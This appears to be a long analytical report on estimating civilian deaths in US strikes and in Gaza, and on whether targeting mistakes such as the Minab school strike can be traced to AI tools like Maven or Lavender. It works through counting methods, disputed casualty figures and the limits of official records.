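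Much of the remaining difference depends on who counts as a civilian. The Department of War excludes civilians who lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities. That rule is reasonable in itself, but someone has to decide who those people were. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that forces treated every man of military age as a legitimate target if they saw him with suspected al-Shabaab members in certain areas. Under that practice, a farmer killed beside a suspect would be counted as a militant.

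In Somalia, a small error of this kind would be enough to explain the whole gap between the official and independent counts. Airwars lists 3,192 to 4,877 militants reportedly killed by US forces, compared with five accepted civilian deaths. If 2 or 3 percent of those militants were really civilians, the number of civilian deaths would be about 91, Airwars' minimum estimate.

The US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific are the clearest case of a dispute about whether the dead were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports at least 221 people killed by August 2026. Southern Command, which carried out the strikes, says none of its 2025 operations was more likely than not to have caused civilian casualties. Both sides agree that people died, but the US government calls them "narco-terrorists".

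The standard of proof can also lower a total, even when it is applied correctly to every report. Suppose the military has ten reports of five deaths each, and the evidence gives each report a 40 percent chance of being true. The expected number of deaths is 20, but the official total is zero because no report is more likely than not to be true. If each report had a 60 percent chance, the official total would be 50, although the expected number is 30. The standard therefore undercounts deaths where evidence is thin, as it is in most places that nobody can visit.

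Sometimes official and independent sources agree that civilians died but disagree about who killed them. The US annual report covers only harm from weapons that US forces operated, while the coalition reports harm jointly without naming the country responsible. In January 2018, US-backed Somali forces attacked an Islamic school near Jameeco Jilyaile, and a local outlet reported that five children and a teacher had died. In its files, Africa Command rated the allegation credible but blamed al-Shabaab for using human shields, and it had not publicly acknowledged the deaths by early 2020.

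A more recent attack, near Jamaame on 15 November 2025, reportedly killed at least 21 people. Airwars' *Somali Military Forces* notes that sources disagree about who was responsible. According to DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*, a later investigation by The Guardian (2026) concluded that US air strikes had killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. DeCamp also reports that Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates with its strike announcements in 2025, so outsiders can no longer compare its first estimate with later findings.

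### How an outside count can be too high

General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition in 2017, wrote that Airwars' claims were "often unsupported by fact" and helped the Islamic State. The Department of War argues more mildly that media reports can be incomplete or wrong and that outside groups lack its intelligence and planning data. Airwars says it often cannot verify claims further.

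Several weaknesses in the method could inflate a total. The assumption of civilian status will sometimes be wrong, because fighters often wear ordinary clothes and relatives may have good reasons to deny that a dead man belonged to an armed group. Two sources can look independent when both have copied the same post. The same event can enter the archive twice under different dates or village names. The Fair grade requires only that an attacker was probably active nearby, and in Mosul the Iraqi army and the Islamic State were killing civilians too. Armed groups also invent deaths, and Airwars sometimes links to their propaganda, though it labels it as propaganda.

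These errors would have to be very large to close the gap. If a fifth of the people in Airwars' minimum for Iraq and Syria were fighters, 6,611 civilians would remain. If other forces had killed a quarter of those, the number would fall to 4,958, still more than three times the coalition's figure. For the coalition's count to be right, nearly all of the roughly 1,200 incidents that Airwars accepts and the coalition does not would have to be false or caused by other forces.

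Airwars' count can also be too low. It leaves out the 7,879 or more deaths in contested incidents, some of which the coalition probably caused. It also can't include families whose deaths nobody reported. The field study suggests that such families were common, at least in the parts of northern Iraq where the Islamic State had controlled communications. Airwars' minimum is a reasonable lower estimate for Iraq and Syria but not a strict lower bound. In Somalia, where far fewer reporters can work, the true figure could be further from the estimate in either direction.

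### The war in Iran and the annual reports

The US military has not yet published a civilian death count for the 2026 war in Iran. Congress requires an annual report on civilian casualties, and the Department of War sent the one for 2025 on 10 August 2026. The report for 2018 was due by 1 May 2019. The 2025 report covers only one US operation in Iran, the June 2025 strikes on three nuclear sites, and Central Command found that they caused no civilian casualties. Figures for the 2026 war should appear in the next report, due in 2027.

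The 2025 report lists 153 civilians killed, the largest official total in years. All were killed in three strikes in Yemen in April 2025, compared with two killed worldwide in 2024, as Al-Monitor (2026) noted. The report's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, but the paragraph below it gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 uses the table's figure for deaths. With the paragraph's figure, it would be 132. Human Rights Watch also gives 68 killed for that strike, so the table is probably correct.

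The first official figure for Iran will probably be low. In February 2026, about ten months after the Yemen strikes, Central Command still had 15 Yemen cases open, all from reports by non-governmental organisations. Three more cases were open in Somalia. Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, write that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. The war in Iran will have produced many more reports, and the Pentagon has cut much of the staff who would assess them.

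For now, much of the public information comes from Iranian officials. *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026), published by the state broadcaster Press TV, reported the official total on 22 November. That figure covers both the 2026 war and the June 2025 war. Iranian authorities had put the earlier toll at about 1,060, which would leave roughly 6,100 for 2026. The total does not separate American strikes from Israeli ones, or civilians from others killed. A government at war also has reasons to emphasise civilian deaths and play down military ones.

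Other counts cover single events. After US strikes on the night of 1 September, Iran's health minister reported 18 dead and 108 wounded across the country. The Iranian Red Crescent reported that four of the dead had been at a wedding, according to *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026). Journalists also record individual families, such as that of a 20-day-old baby in *The Short Life of a Newborn During the Iran War* (Salehi and Turse, 2026).

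These numbers are not yet enough to calculate a harm rate. Dividing 7,200 deaths by the 13,000 targets that the Pentagon says US forces struck in 38 days would give about 0.55 deaths per target. But the deaths include soldiers and come from two wars and two attacking countries, while the targets cover only those 38 days of US strikes. A usable rate would require at least the date and location of each US strike and each victim's death.

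## Estimating total deaths and the civilian share from incomplete records

Gaza's casualty records are much better than Iran's. The Health Ministry publishes the names and ages of the dead, researchers have estimated how many deaths its list misses, and a leak has shown how many fighters the Israeli army believes it killed. Together, these sources allow estimates of the total number of deaths and the share who were civilians. A high civilian share alone does not show that AI systems choose targets badly.

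### How capture-recapture works

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate a total that includes people nobody recorded. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a hospital has a list of 600 dead, a burial society has a list of 400, and 240 names are on both. The hospital list contains 240 of the burial society's 400 people, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of everyone who died, then 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000 people died. In general:

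estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both lists

Together the lists name 600 + 400 − 240 = 760 different people, so the method adds an estimated 240 people who are on neither list. This number matches the overlap only by coincidence. With lists of the same size, a smaller overlap would give a larger estimate.

The calculation is only right under these assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period, place and kind of death.
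- Every entry is a real death, and no list counts anyone twice.
- Analysts can tell when an entry on one list is the same person as an entry on the other.
- Being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other.
- For at least one of the lists, everyone who died had the same chance of being on it.

Missed matches push the estimate up. If different spellings hide 24 of the 240 matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 600 × 400 ÷ 216, or 1,111.

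The last two assumptions cause the most trouble in wars, because a death that is easy for one organisation to record is usually easy for others too. Suppose that 500 people die in a city and 500 in remote villages, and that both lists are much better in the city:

| Place | True deaths | Hospital list | Burial list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 450 | 350 | 315 | 500 |
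| Villages | 500 | 150 | 50 | 15 | 500 |
| Both, analysed together | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 330 | 727 |

Although neither organisation copied from the other, both found mostly city deaths, so their lists overlap heavily. This overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many deaths are missing, which makes the estimated total more than a quarter too low. The 95 percent confidence interval, about 705 to 749, doesn't contain the true number because it accounts only for random variation. Analysing the city and the villages separately would fix the problem here, but this approach requires knowing what made some deaths harder to record.

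Lists can also overlap too little. If families report a death to one organisation only when the other has no record of it, the overlap might be 160 instead of 240, and the estimate would be 1,500. Direct referrals from one list to another have the opposite effect, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. *Accounting for Civilian Casualties* (Jewell, Spagat and Jewell, 2018), a survey of counting methods, cites a paper on that problem.

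Analysts cannot tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. With three, they can fit models that allow some pairs to be related, though several models may fit about equally well and give quite different totals.

### The Lancet study

Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine applied the method to deaths from injuries in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, in a study published in The Lancet in January 2025. They used three lists of deaths, drawn from hospital morgue records, an online Health Ministry form for Palestinians to report relatives' deaths, and obituaries on public social media pages (UN Women, 2025). According to Dawn, the form asked for ID numbers as well as names and ages, which should have made it easier to match deaths across the lists.

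The researchers estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The estimate is 70 percent higher than the ministry's count of 37,877, and the count is 41 percent lower than the estimate. Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, a copy of the journal's press release, incorrectly describes the estimate as 41 percent higher than the count.

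Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the study is not fully independent of official figures. Dependence between the lists could also bias the estimate either way. Families with internet access could both fill in the form and post an obituary, which would make the estimate too low. Families might also have skipped the form if a morgue had already registered the body, which would make the estimate too high.

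Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths and had no part in the work, told the NZ Herald that it convinced him the true toll was higher than the official one, probably substantially. But he thought the total was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper conveyed. He and his co-authors later pointed out that the confidence intervals of the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. The bottom of that range is a quarter above the ministry's count.

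The study left out deaths from hunger, disease and lack of medical care. The Journal reports that the study also left out the thousands of missing people believed to be under the rubble.

### The household survey

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, did not use the ministry's records. For their Gaza Mortality Survey, ten two-person teams from a Palestinian polling organisation interviewed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. In each household, an adult first listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then said whether each person was alive, dead, missing, in prison or gone from Gaza. Listing the members first made it harder for several relatives to report the same death.

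The teams could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled from those areas to the accessible middle and south. They sampled separately from tents, shelters such as schools, and ordinary homes. The researchers then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the pre-war population by age, sex, home district and household size.

The sample of 9,729 people included 393 violent deaths, which scale up to an estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025 (95 percent interval 63,600 to 86,800), or about 3.4 percent of Gaza's pre-war population. The survey also found about 8,540 more non-violent deaths than normal.

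| | Lancet study | Gaza Mortality Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period, from 7 October 2023 | To 30 June 2024 | To 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated violent deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95% confidence interval | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Health Ministry's count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Estimate ÷ ministry's count | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| Women, children and older people among the dead | 59% | 56% |

Two very different methods both indicate that the ministry undercounted deaths by about 26,000. The similar gaps could mean that the ministry missed most of those deaths in the first nine months and kept up better afterwards, but the intervals are more than 23,000 deaths wide, which is too wide to confirm this.

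Each violent death recorded in the survey represents about 191 deaths in Gaza, so a problem with a few interviewers can shift the total by thousands. One team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues reported this and recalculated without that team, which gave 64,100 deaths (54,100 to 74,100). They kept the team's data in the main estimate because it had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families.

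The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin reanalysed the published data and disputed that decision. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, they also found that interviewers had covered only small parts of their assigned areas and that sampling areas overlapped. Zlochin writes in The Jewish Chronicle that the households this team surveyed averaged 3.7 people and a second team's averaged 2.8, compared with 5.5 in the general population. The second team also reported about twice as many deaths as the rest. Leaving out both teams cuts the estimate by more than a fifth.

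The household sizes are the strongest part of this criticism. Heavy bombing in one area could explain a high death count, but it doesn't obviously explain why so few children lived in the homes these teams visited. Zlochin also says that in one place, one team recorded deaths in 10 of 20 households while another team a few buildings away recorded none. The survey researchers replied that they had noticed and discussed these anomalies early on, and that the weighting adjusts for imbalances in who answered.

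Removing the teams that recorded the most deaths always lowers the estimate, and will make it too low if one of them really was in a badly hit area. Even without both teams, the estimate would be just under 60,000, about 20 percent above the ministry's count, though that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Other flaws lower the survey's estimate. Interviewers could not reach families in which nobody survived, or people still living in the north. Spagat and colleagues calculated that higher mortality in the areas they could not enter could raise the estimate by 7 to 27 percent. They also counted all of an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. The ministry's count is therefore very probably too low, but the size of the undercount is much less certain than either published interval suggests.

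### The newest totals and Israel's position

By 5 December 2026 the ministry had counted 74,812 dead, including 1,739 people killed since the ceasefire of October 2025 (WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026)). The survey had estimated almost exactly the same number for January 2025, nearly two years earlier.

It is not safe to apply the survey's undercount to the new total, which would give about 115,000 deaths, because the ministry keeps adding older deaths. At the end of January 2026 its total was 71,667, of whom over 450 had died since the ceasefire. The total has since risen by about 3,100, while the number killed since the ceasefire rose by only about 1,300. Most of the other 1,800 were presumably newly recorded earlier deaths, some of them added after crews recovered bodies from the rubble. The undercount has therefore probably shrunk, but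 nobody has measured it again.

*Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, a 2025 paper, cites three studies that found no systematic over-reporting in data from Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry, which Israeli officials argued for much of the war could not be trusted. In January 2026 a senior Israeli officer told reporters, on condition of anonymity, that the army put the death toll at around 70,000, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas*. The officer said the army was still reviewing how many of the dead were fighters.

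The Israeli army has not officially confirmed the reported total of 70,000 deaths. ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza* quotes its spokesperson as saying that the published details "do not reflect official IDF data". Even so, the dispute has shifted from how many people died to who they were. The army says about 25,000 of the dead were Hamas fighters, according to The Jerusalem Post. It also blames Hamas for some of the deaths, through executions and rockets that fell short.

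### The civilian share from a list of named fighters

One way to estimate the civilian share is to subtract the fighters a military believes it killed from all deaths. The Israeli intelligence database that +972 Magazine and its partners reported on in August 2025 makes this possible because it lists fighters by name.

In May 2025 the army counted 8,900 dead fighters. Set against the ministry's total of 53,000 dead, that gives a civilian share of 83 percent. Counting only the 7,330 fighters whose deaths the army was certain of gives 86 percent.

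The result depends on both numbers, and different sources for them give very different shares:

| Fighters killed | All deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 8,900 (database, May 2025) | 53,000 (ministry) | 83% |
| 8,900 (database, May 2025) | 81,000 (ministry, corrected by the survey's undercount) | 89% |
| 20,000 (Israel's chief of staff, January 2025) | 46,000 (ministry) | 57% |
| 25,000 (Israeli army, January 2026) | 70,000 (Israeli officer's estimate) | 64% |

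Civilians are a majority in every row, including those that use the army's public claims. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's ratio of one civilian per fighter would have required 26,500 dead fighters by May 2025, nearly three times the number in the database.

The database missed some fighters. Intelligence sources told the journalists that it leaves out people who fought without belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and members whom the army could not identify by name. Fighters buried in collapsed tunnels, for example, may never be identified. The database also leaves out Hamas politicians such as mayors, whom Israel treats as targets but who are not fighters.

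The list could also produce errors in the other direction, because anyone listed by mistake who then died counts as a fighter. It is based on documents that the army says it took from the two groups, and the journalists could not verify the documents. One outside figure supports the database's low total. The Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada said that Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials estimated in December 2024 that they had lost about 6,500 members, including some from the political wing.

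The army's public figures are based on weaker evidence. They fell from 17,000 in August 2024 to 14,000 two months later, and a security source said the early figures relied on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed.

The 25,000 claim is also hard to reconcile with the database. Between May 2025 and January 2026 the accepted death toll rose by about 17,000, from 53,000 to 70,000. If the database was complete in May, about 16,100 of them, or 95 percent, would have had to be fighters. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), which uses data from the conflict monitor Acled, instead puts the civilian share at about 94 percent for March to September 2025. Either the database missed many thousands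 of fighters or the 25,000 includes many thousands of people who were not fighters. The army, which rejects the journalists' figures, has not explained the difference.

### The civilian share from the ages and sexes of the dead

A second method needs no military records. If attacks killed civilian men and women in roughly equal numbers, any extra men among the dead would be fighters.

Spagat and colleagues estimated that 32,900 men and 16,600 women aged 18 to 64 had died violently by January 2025. That is 16,300 more men than women, or 22 percent of all violent deaths, which gives a civilian share of 78 percent. Both estimates come from a sample, and if their errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference is about 9,500 to 23,100, which corresponds to a civilian share of 69 to 87 percent.

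This is a rough calculation, because civilian men and women do not face the same risks. Men may be more likely to go out for food, dig neighbours out of rubble or stay behind to guard a house, and soldiers may be quicker to shoot at them. Each of these differences would make the method count dead civilian men as fighters.

In the survey sample, 23 boys and 16 girls aged 5 to 11, who were too young to fight, died violently. If civilian men and women died in the same ratio as these boys and girls, 23,900 of the dead men would be civilians and about 9,000 would be fighters, which would put the civilian share at 88 percent. But 39 deaths are too few to establish the ratio, and the difference between boys and girls could easily be chance.

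The method can also miss fighters, because it leaves out those who were women, under 18 or over 64, and it counts nobody who is missing. About 8,470 of the 12,200 missing people were men aged 18 to 64, and some may be fighters who died in tunnels. If every missing person were dead, which the survey describes as implausible, the extra men would make up 28 percent of the dead and the civilian share would fall to 72 percent.

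A simpler lower limit on the civilian share requires no assumption about risk. Women, children and older people made up 56 percent of the dead. If all of them were civilians, the civilian share was at least 56 percent, even if every dead man aged 18 to 64 was a fighter.

Anyone who applies the method to the ministry's list instead should check the dates. The UN's published breakdowns cover only deaths the ministry had fully identified by 31 December 2025, according to OCHA's *Reported impact snapshot* (2026), while the total keeps growing.

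The two methods give civilian shares of 83 and 78 percent, which is closer than their weaknesses would suggest. Neither method can measure how the share differed between kinds of attack. The share clearly changed over time. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported in July 2026 that the army had killed about 420 fighters since the ceasefire, and that at least half of the dead in that period were probably combatants.

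### From a high civilian share to a high AI error rate

Commentators often mention AI targeting and Gaza's death toll together. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, write that Lavender and Gospel "have been programmed to accept up to 100 civilian casualties" for one suspected fighter, then add that more than 75,000 people are estimated to have died. They don't calculate an error rate, and it would take several doubtful premises to conclude, as a reader easily could, that the software killed most of the 75,000 by mistake.

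Estimating the targeting error rate from total deaths assumes that the dead were killed in strikes on chosen targets. Many died in other ways. Ground troops also shot people, as in Rafah, and some people were killed by Hamas rockets that fell short. No published record divides Gaza's dead by cause in enough detail to remove these deaths from the total.

Using the overall civilian share of deaths to measure the software's error rate also assumes that software proposed all the targets. Israeli analysts chose targets too, and the army has not said which strikes came from which source. Without that information, the overall share cannot show whether strikes on targets proposed by software killed a higher or lower proportion of civilians than other strikes. Suppose that 50,000 people died, 85 percent of them civilians, and that 20,000 of the deaths came from strikes on targets that software proposed.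 The overall share would be 85 percent if civilians were 70 percent of those 20,000 and 95 percent of everyone else, but also if they were 95 percent of the 20,000 and about 78 percent of everyone else.

A very high civilian share of deaths can occur without AI-assisted targeting. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program told +972 Magazine that, in the conflicts the program has tracked since 1989, civilians made up a larger proportion of the dead only in Rwanda, in Srebrenica and during the siege of Mariupol. The killings in Rwanda and Srebrenica happened in the 1990s, long before AI-assisted targeting.

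Another premise is that civilians died because somebody had misidentified the target. In Gaza commanders accepted many bystander deaths in advance, and these deaths would have happened with a perfect target list. Their effect is easy to calculate for strikes on individuals. If every strike kills the person it is aimed at, and all bystanders are civilians, then:

civilian share = 1 − precision ÷ (1 + bystanders killed per strike)

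Here are two invented armies that each carry out 1,000 such strikes:

| | Accurate classifier | Inaccurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 30% |
| Bystanders killed per strike | 5 | 1 |
| Fighters killed | 900 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged people killed | 100 | 700 |
| Bystanders killed | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| All deaths | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Civilian share | 85% | 85% |

The two armies have the same civilian share of deaths, although one army's classifier is wrong seven times as often as the other's. The army with the better classifier also kills three times as many civilians, because its commanders accept more bystander deaths. A perfect classifier would lower that army's civilian share only from 85 to 83 percent.

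With the 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender, the formula gives the database's 83 percent civilian share if strikes kill an average of about 4.4 bystanders each. The reported allowances for junior militants were several times higher, so Gaza's civilian share is consistent with a classifier of that accuracy, but also with a much less accurate one and fewer bystander deaths per strike.

A strike that hits the right man's house while he is out kills no fighter, so it affects the civilian share in the same way as a strike on a man the software wrongly flagged.

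A more serious problem is that both ways of measuring the civilian share tend to count misidentified men as fighters. If software wrongly flags a man and he is killed, the army may log him as a militant. If he was between 18 and 64, he also adds to the extra men whom the age and sex method counts as fighters. Suppose the wrongly flagged people in the table are all adult men, each army logs every target as a fighter, and equal numbers of men and women die as bystanders. Both methods would then find 1,000 fighters for each army, and the measured civilian share would be 83 percent with the accurate classifier and 50 percent with the inaccurate one.

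The worse software would look much better on these measurements. The bias is smaller if the army checks identities after a strike, as its intelligence database was meant to do, but a check based on the intelligence that produced the target will tend to repeat the mistake.

Knowing the number of deaths per strike would seem to solve the problem, because the formula can be rearranged:

precision = fighters' share of the dead × deaths per strike

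With the true shares, this gives 15% × 6 = 90% for the accurate classifier and 15% × 2 = 30% for the inaccurate one. With the measured shares, it gives 100% for both, since the army logs every target as a fighter. Calculating the precision therefore requires evidence about who each target was from a source other than the army, such as interviews with relatives or an armed group's own announcements of its dead.

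## Tracing a single strike's error to the AI or away from it

Interviews with relatives can show that a strike killed the wrong person. To attribute that mistake to an AI system, an outsider also needs to know whether the attacker used AI to choose the target, and what the software contributed. The US military could not tell journalists whether AI had been involved in a death it had already acknowledged.

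### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. Airwars investigated the case with The Independent and published the results in March 2026.

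Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that machine-learning software had helped find the night's targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes. It also sent al-Rawi's brother a condolence letter, dated January 2025, which did not describe the strike.

Airwars asked whether AI caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore described.

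The second answer makes the first much less useful. If staff do not record when they use AI, an investigator who finds no record of it cannot tell whether the software played a part. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

Knowing that AI was involved would still not show whether it caused the error. Al-Rawi was beside the car, not in it, and the military has not said publicly whom or what it meant to hit. If software picked out the car correctly, the mistake may have been a casualty forecast that missed a man standing in the dark. If the car had no military use, it was misidentified, and one would have to find out whether the software or a person made that mistake. Outsiders rarely learn at which step the software was used. In one exception, a 2019 strike in Syria, reporters found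 that Maven had detected a vehicle before a commander called in the attack, according to a summary in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*.

### What a label could and could not do

Airwars reports that in 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Labelling AI work is therefore possible within the US intelligence system, at least for finished products.

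The label would be useful after a strike only if the strike log could be linked to it. Suppose a target file cites five intelligence products by number, and two of them carry the AI label. If the strike log gives the target file's number, a clerk can use a single search to list every strike that relied on a labelled product. Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that nobody could do this for the strikes of February 2024.

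Labeling a strike only as "AI" would also become less informative as AI spreads. Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so nearly all of them would get the same label, whether the software proposed the target or only displayed a map. The record needs to include what the software did.

### How many people died in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, on the first day of the war in Iran, is the best-documented targeting error in which AI may have played a part. Even so, counts of the dead range from 156 to 182.

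A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 people killed in the Minab strike, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The local prosecutor and Amnesty International both give a total of 156. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) breaks the prosecutor's total down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which add up to 155. Early press reports gave higher figures, such as "at least 175" in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

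Iranian state media gave a figure of 168 dead, but outlets disagree about whether it counts everyone killed or only children. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, gives 168 as the total. A CNN story carried by Egypt Independent gives 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. The CNN version is probably a misreading, because it implies 45 more dead children than the UN mission found.

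The Iranian judiciary's first breakdown is also inconsistent. According to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the judiciary announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. By these figures, more boys than girls died, so the usual description of a "girls' school" is incomplete. The UN mission's 157 is the best figure available because its investigators were independent of both governments and the most detailed Iranian count is almost the same.

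### How the school became a target

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an analysis of satellite images that found a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

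A Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 gives the fullest account of what went wrong inside the US military, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account at length. An American analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility in 2026.

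Maven then included the site among the targets it recommended for the first day, according to EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff using Maven did target list work in minutes that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag this site. No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site, after cuts had left Central Command's civilian harm team with one person.

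Two cruise missiles hit the school. The UN mission concluded that they were aimed at the building, so the damage did not come from a stray missile or from the attack on the compound next door, where Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit 12 other structures. Outsiders are well placed to establish that someone aimed at the school, using craters, satellite images and missile fragments, but they can't determine the reason from that evidence.

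The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and said the United States had acted recklessly, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The State Department said it gives the report no credibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has gone only as far as testifying in May that the event "correlated" with an American attack.

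### What the inquiry has and has not released

The military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, nine months after the strike.

The usual checks after a strike may also have stopped early. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that staff finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week. These stages covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target. A strike that hits its aim point passes that check even if the aim point is a school.

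In the third stage, analysts, generally from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the available intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July. One of CNN's sources said it could not run alongside the independent investigation led by an officer from outside Central Command. Another official said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. The investigators had submitted findings in April, but the military wanted to examine the causes further because some of the mistakes went back years.

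Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date by the 26th. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Until the findings are public, much of what outsiders know about Maven's role depends on unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame the software, another office or their superiors.

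### A failure of people and data, or too much reliance on AI

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) argues that the real problem is how the Pentagon selects targets. Crootof cites two mistaken American strikes, one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in Kabul in 2021. In both cases, Crootof writes, operators interpreted ambiguous information as evidence that the target was legitimate. In Minab, the wrong label also predated the war by several years.

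CNN's reporting supports this view. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, people dismissed a correct warning from the software. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though the Pentagon had not published anything to confirm it.

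Bloomberg's sources put more weight on the software, or on how people used it, saying that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. People who expect a system to catch stale data have less reason to look for it themselves, which is a form of automation bias. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of targeting decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

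CNN describes alerts that people ignored and Bloomberg describes a flag that never came, but both accounts could be true. A system needs only a date to warn that a file has not been checked for a long time, but it has to compare the file with recent images to detect that a supposed naval building has a playground. CNN's "target-development platform" may also be a different program from Maven. Staff who learned to ignore one system's alerts might still have assumed that another system would catch anything serious.

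Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A user could fairly expect a system that recommends targets to check whether the evidence for them is current, though Palantir's description is reasonable for a system that passes on what a database contains. Palantir has since added that ability to check. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

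These changes show that the developers thought the missing check was technically possible. They are not an admission that Maven caused the strike, since people often add safeguards after accidents that had other causes. Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence database itself, so the next user could see the same wrong label.

As part of the inquiry, officials examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Public evidence links the error to a database entry and the recommendation based on it. There is no public evidence that a language model invented the target or that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a barracks.

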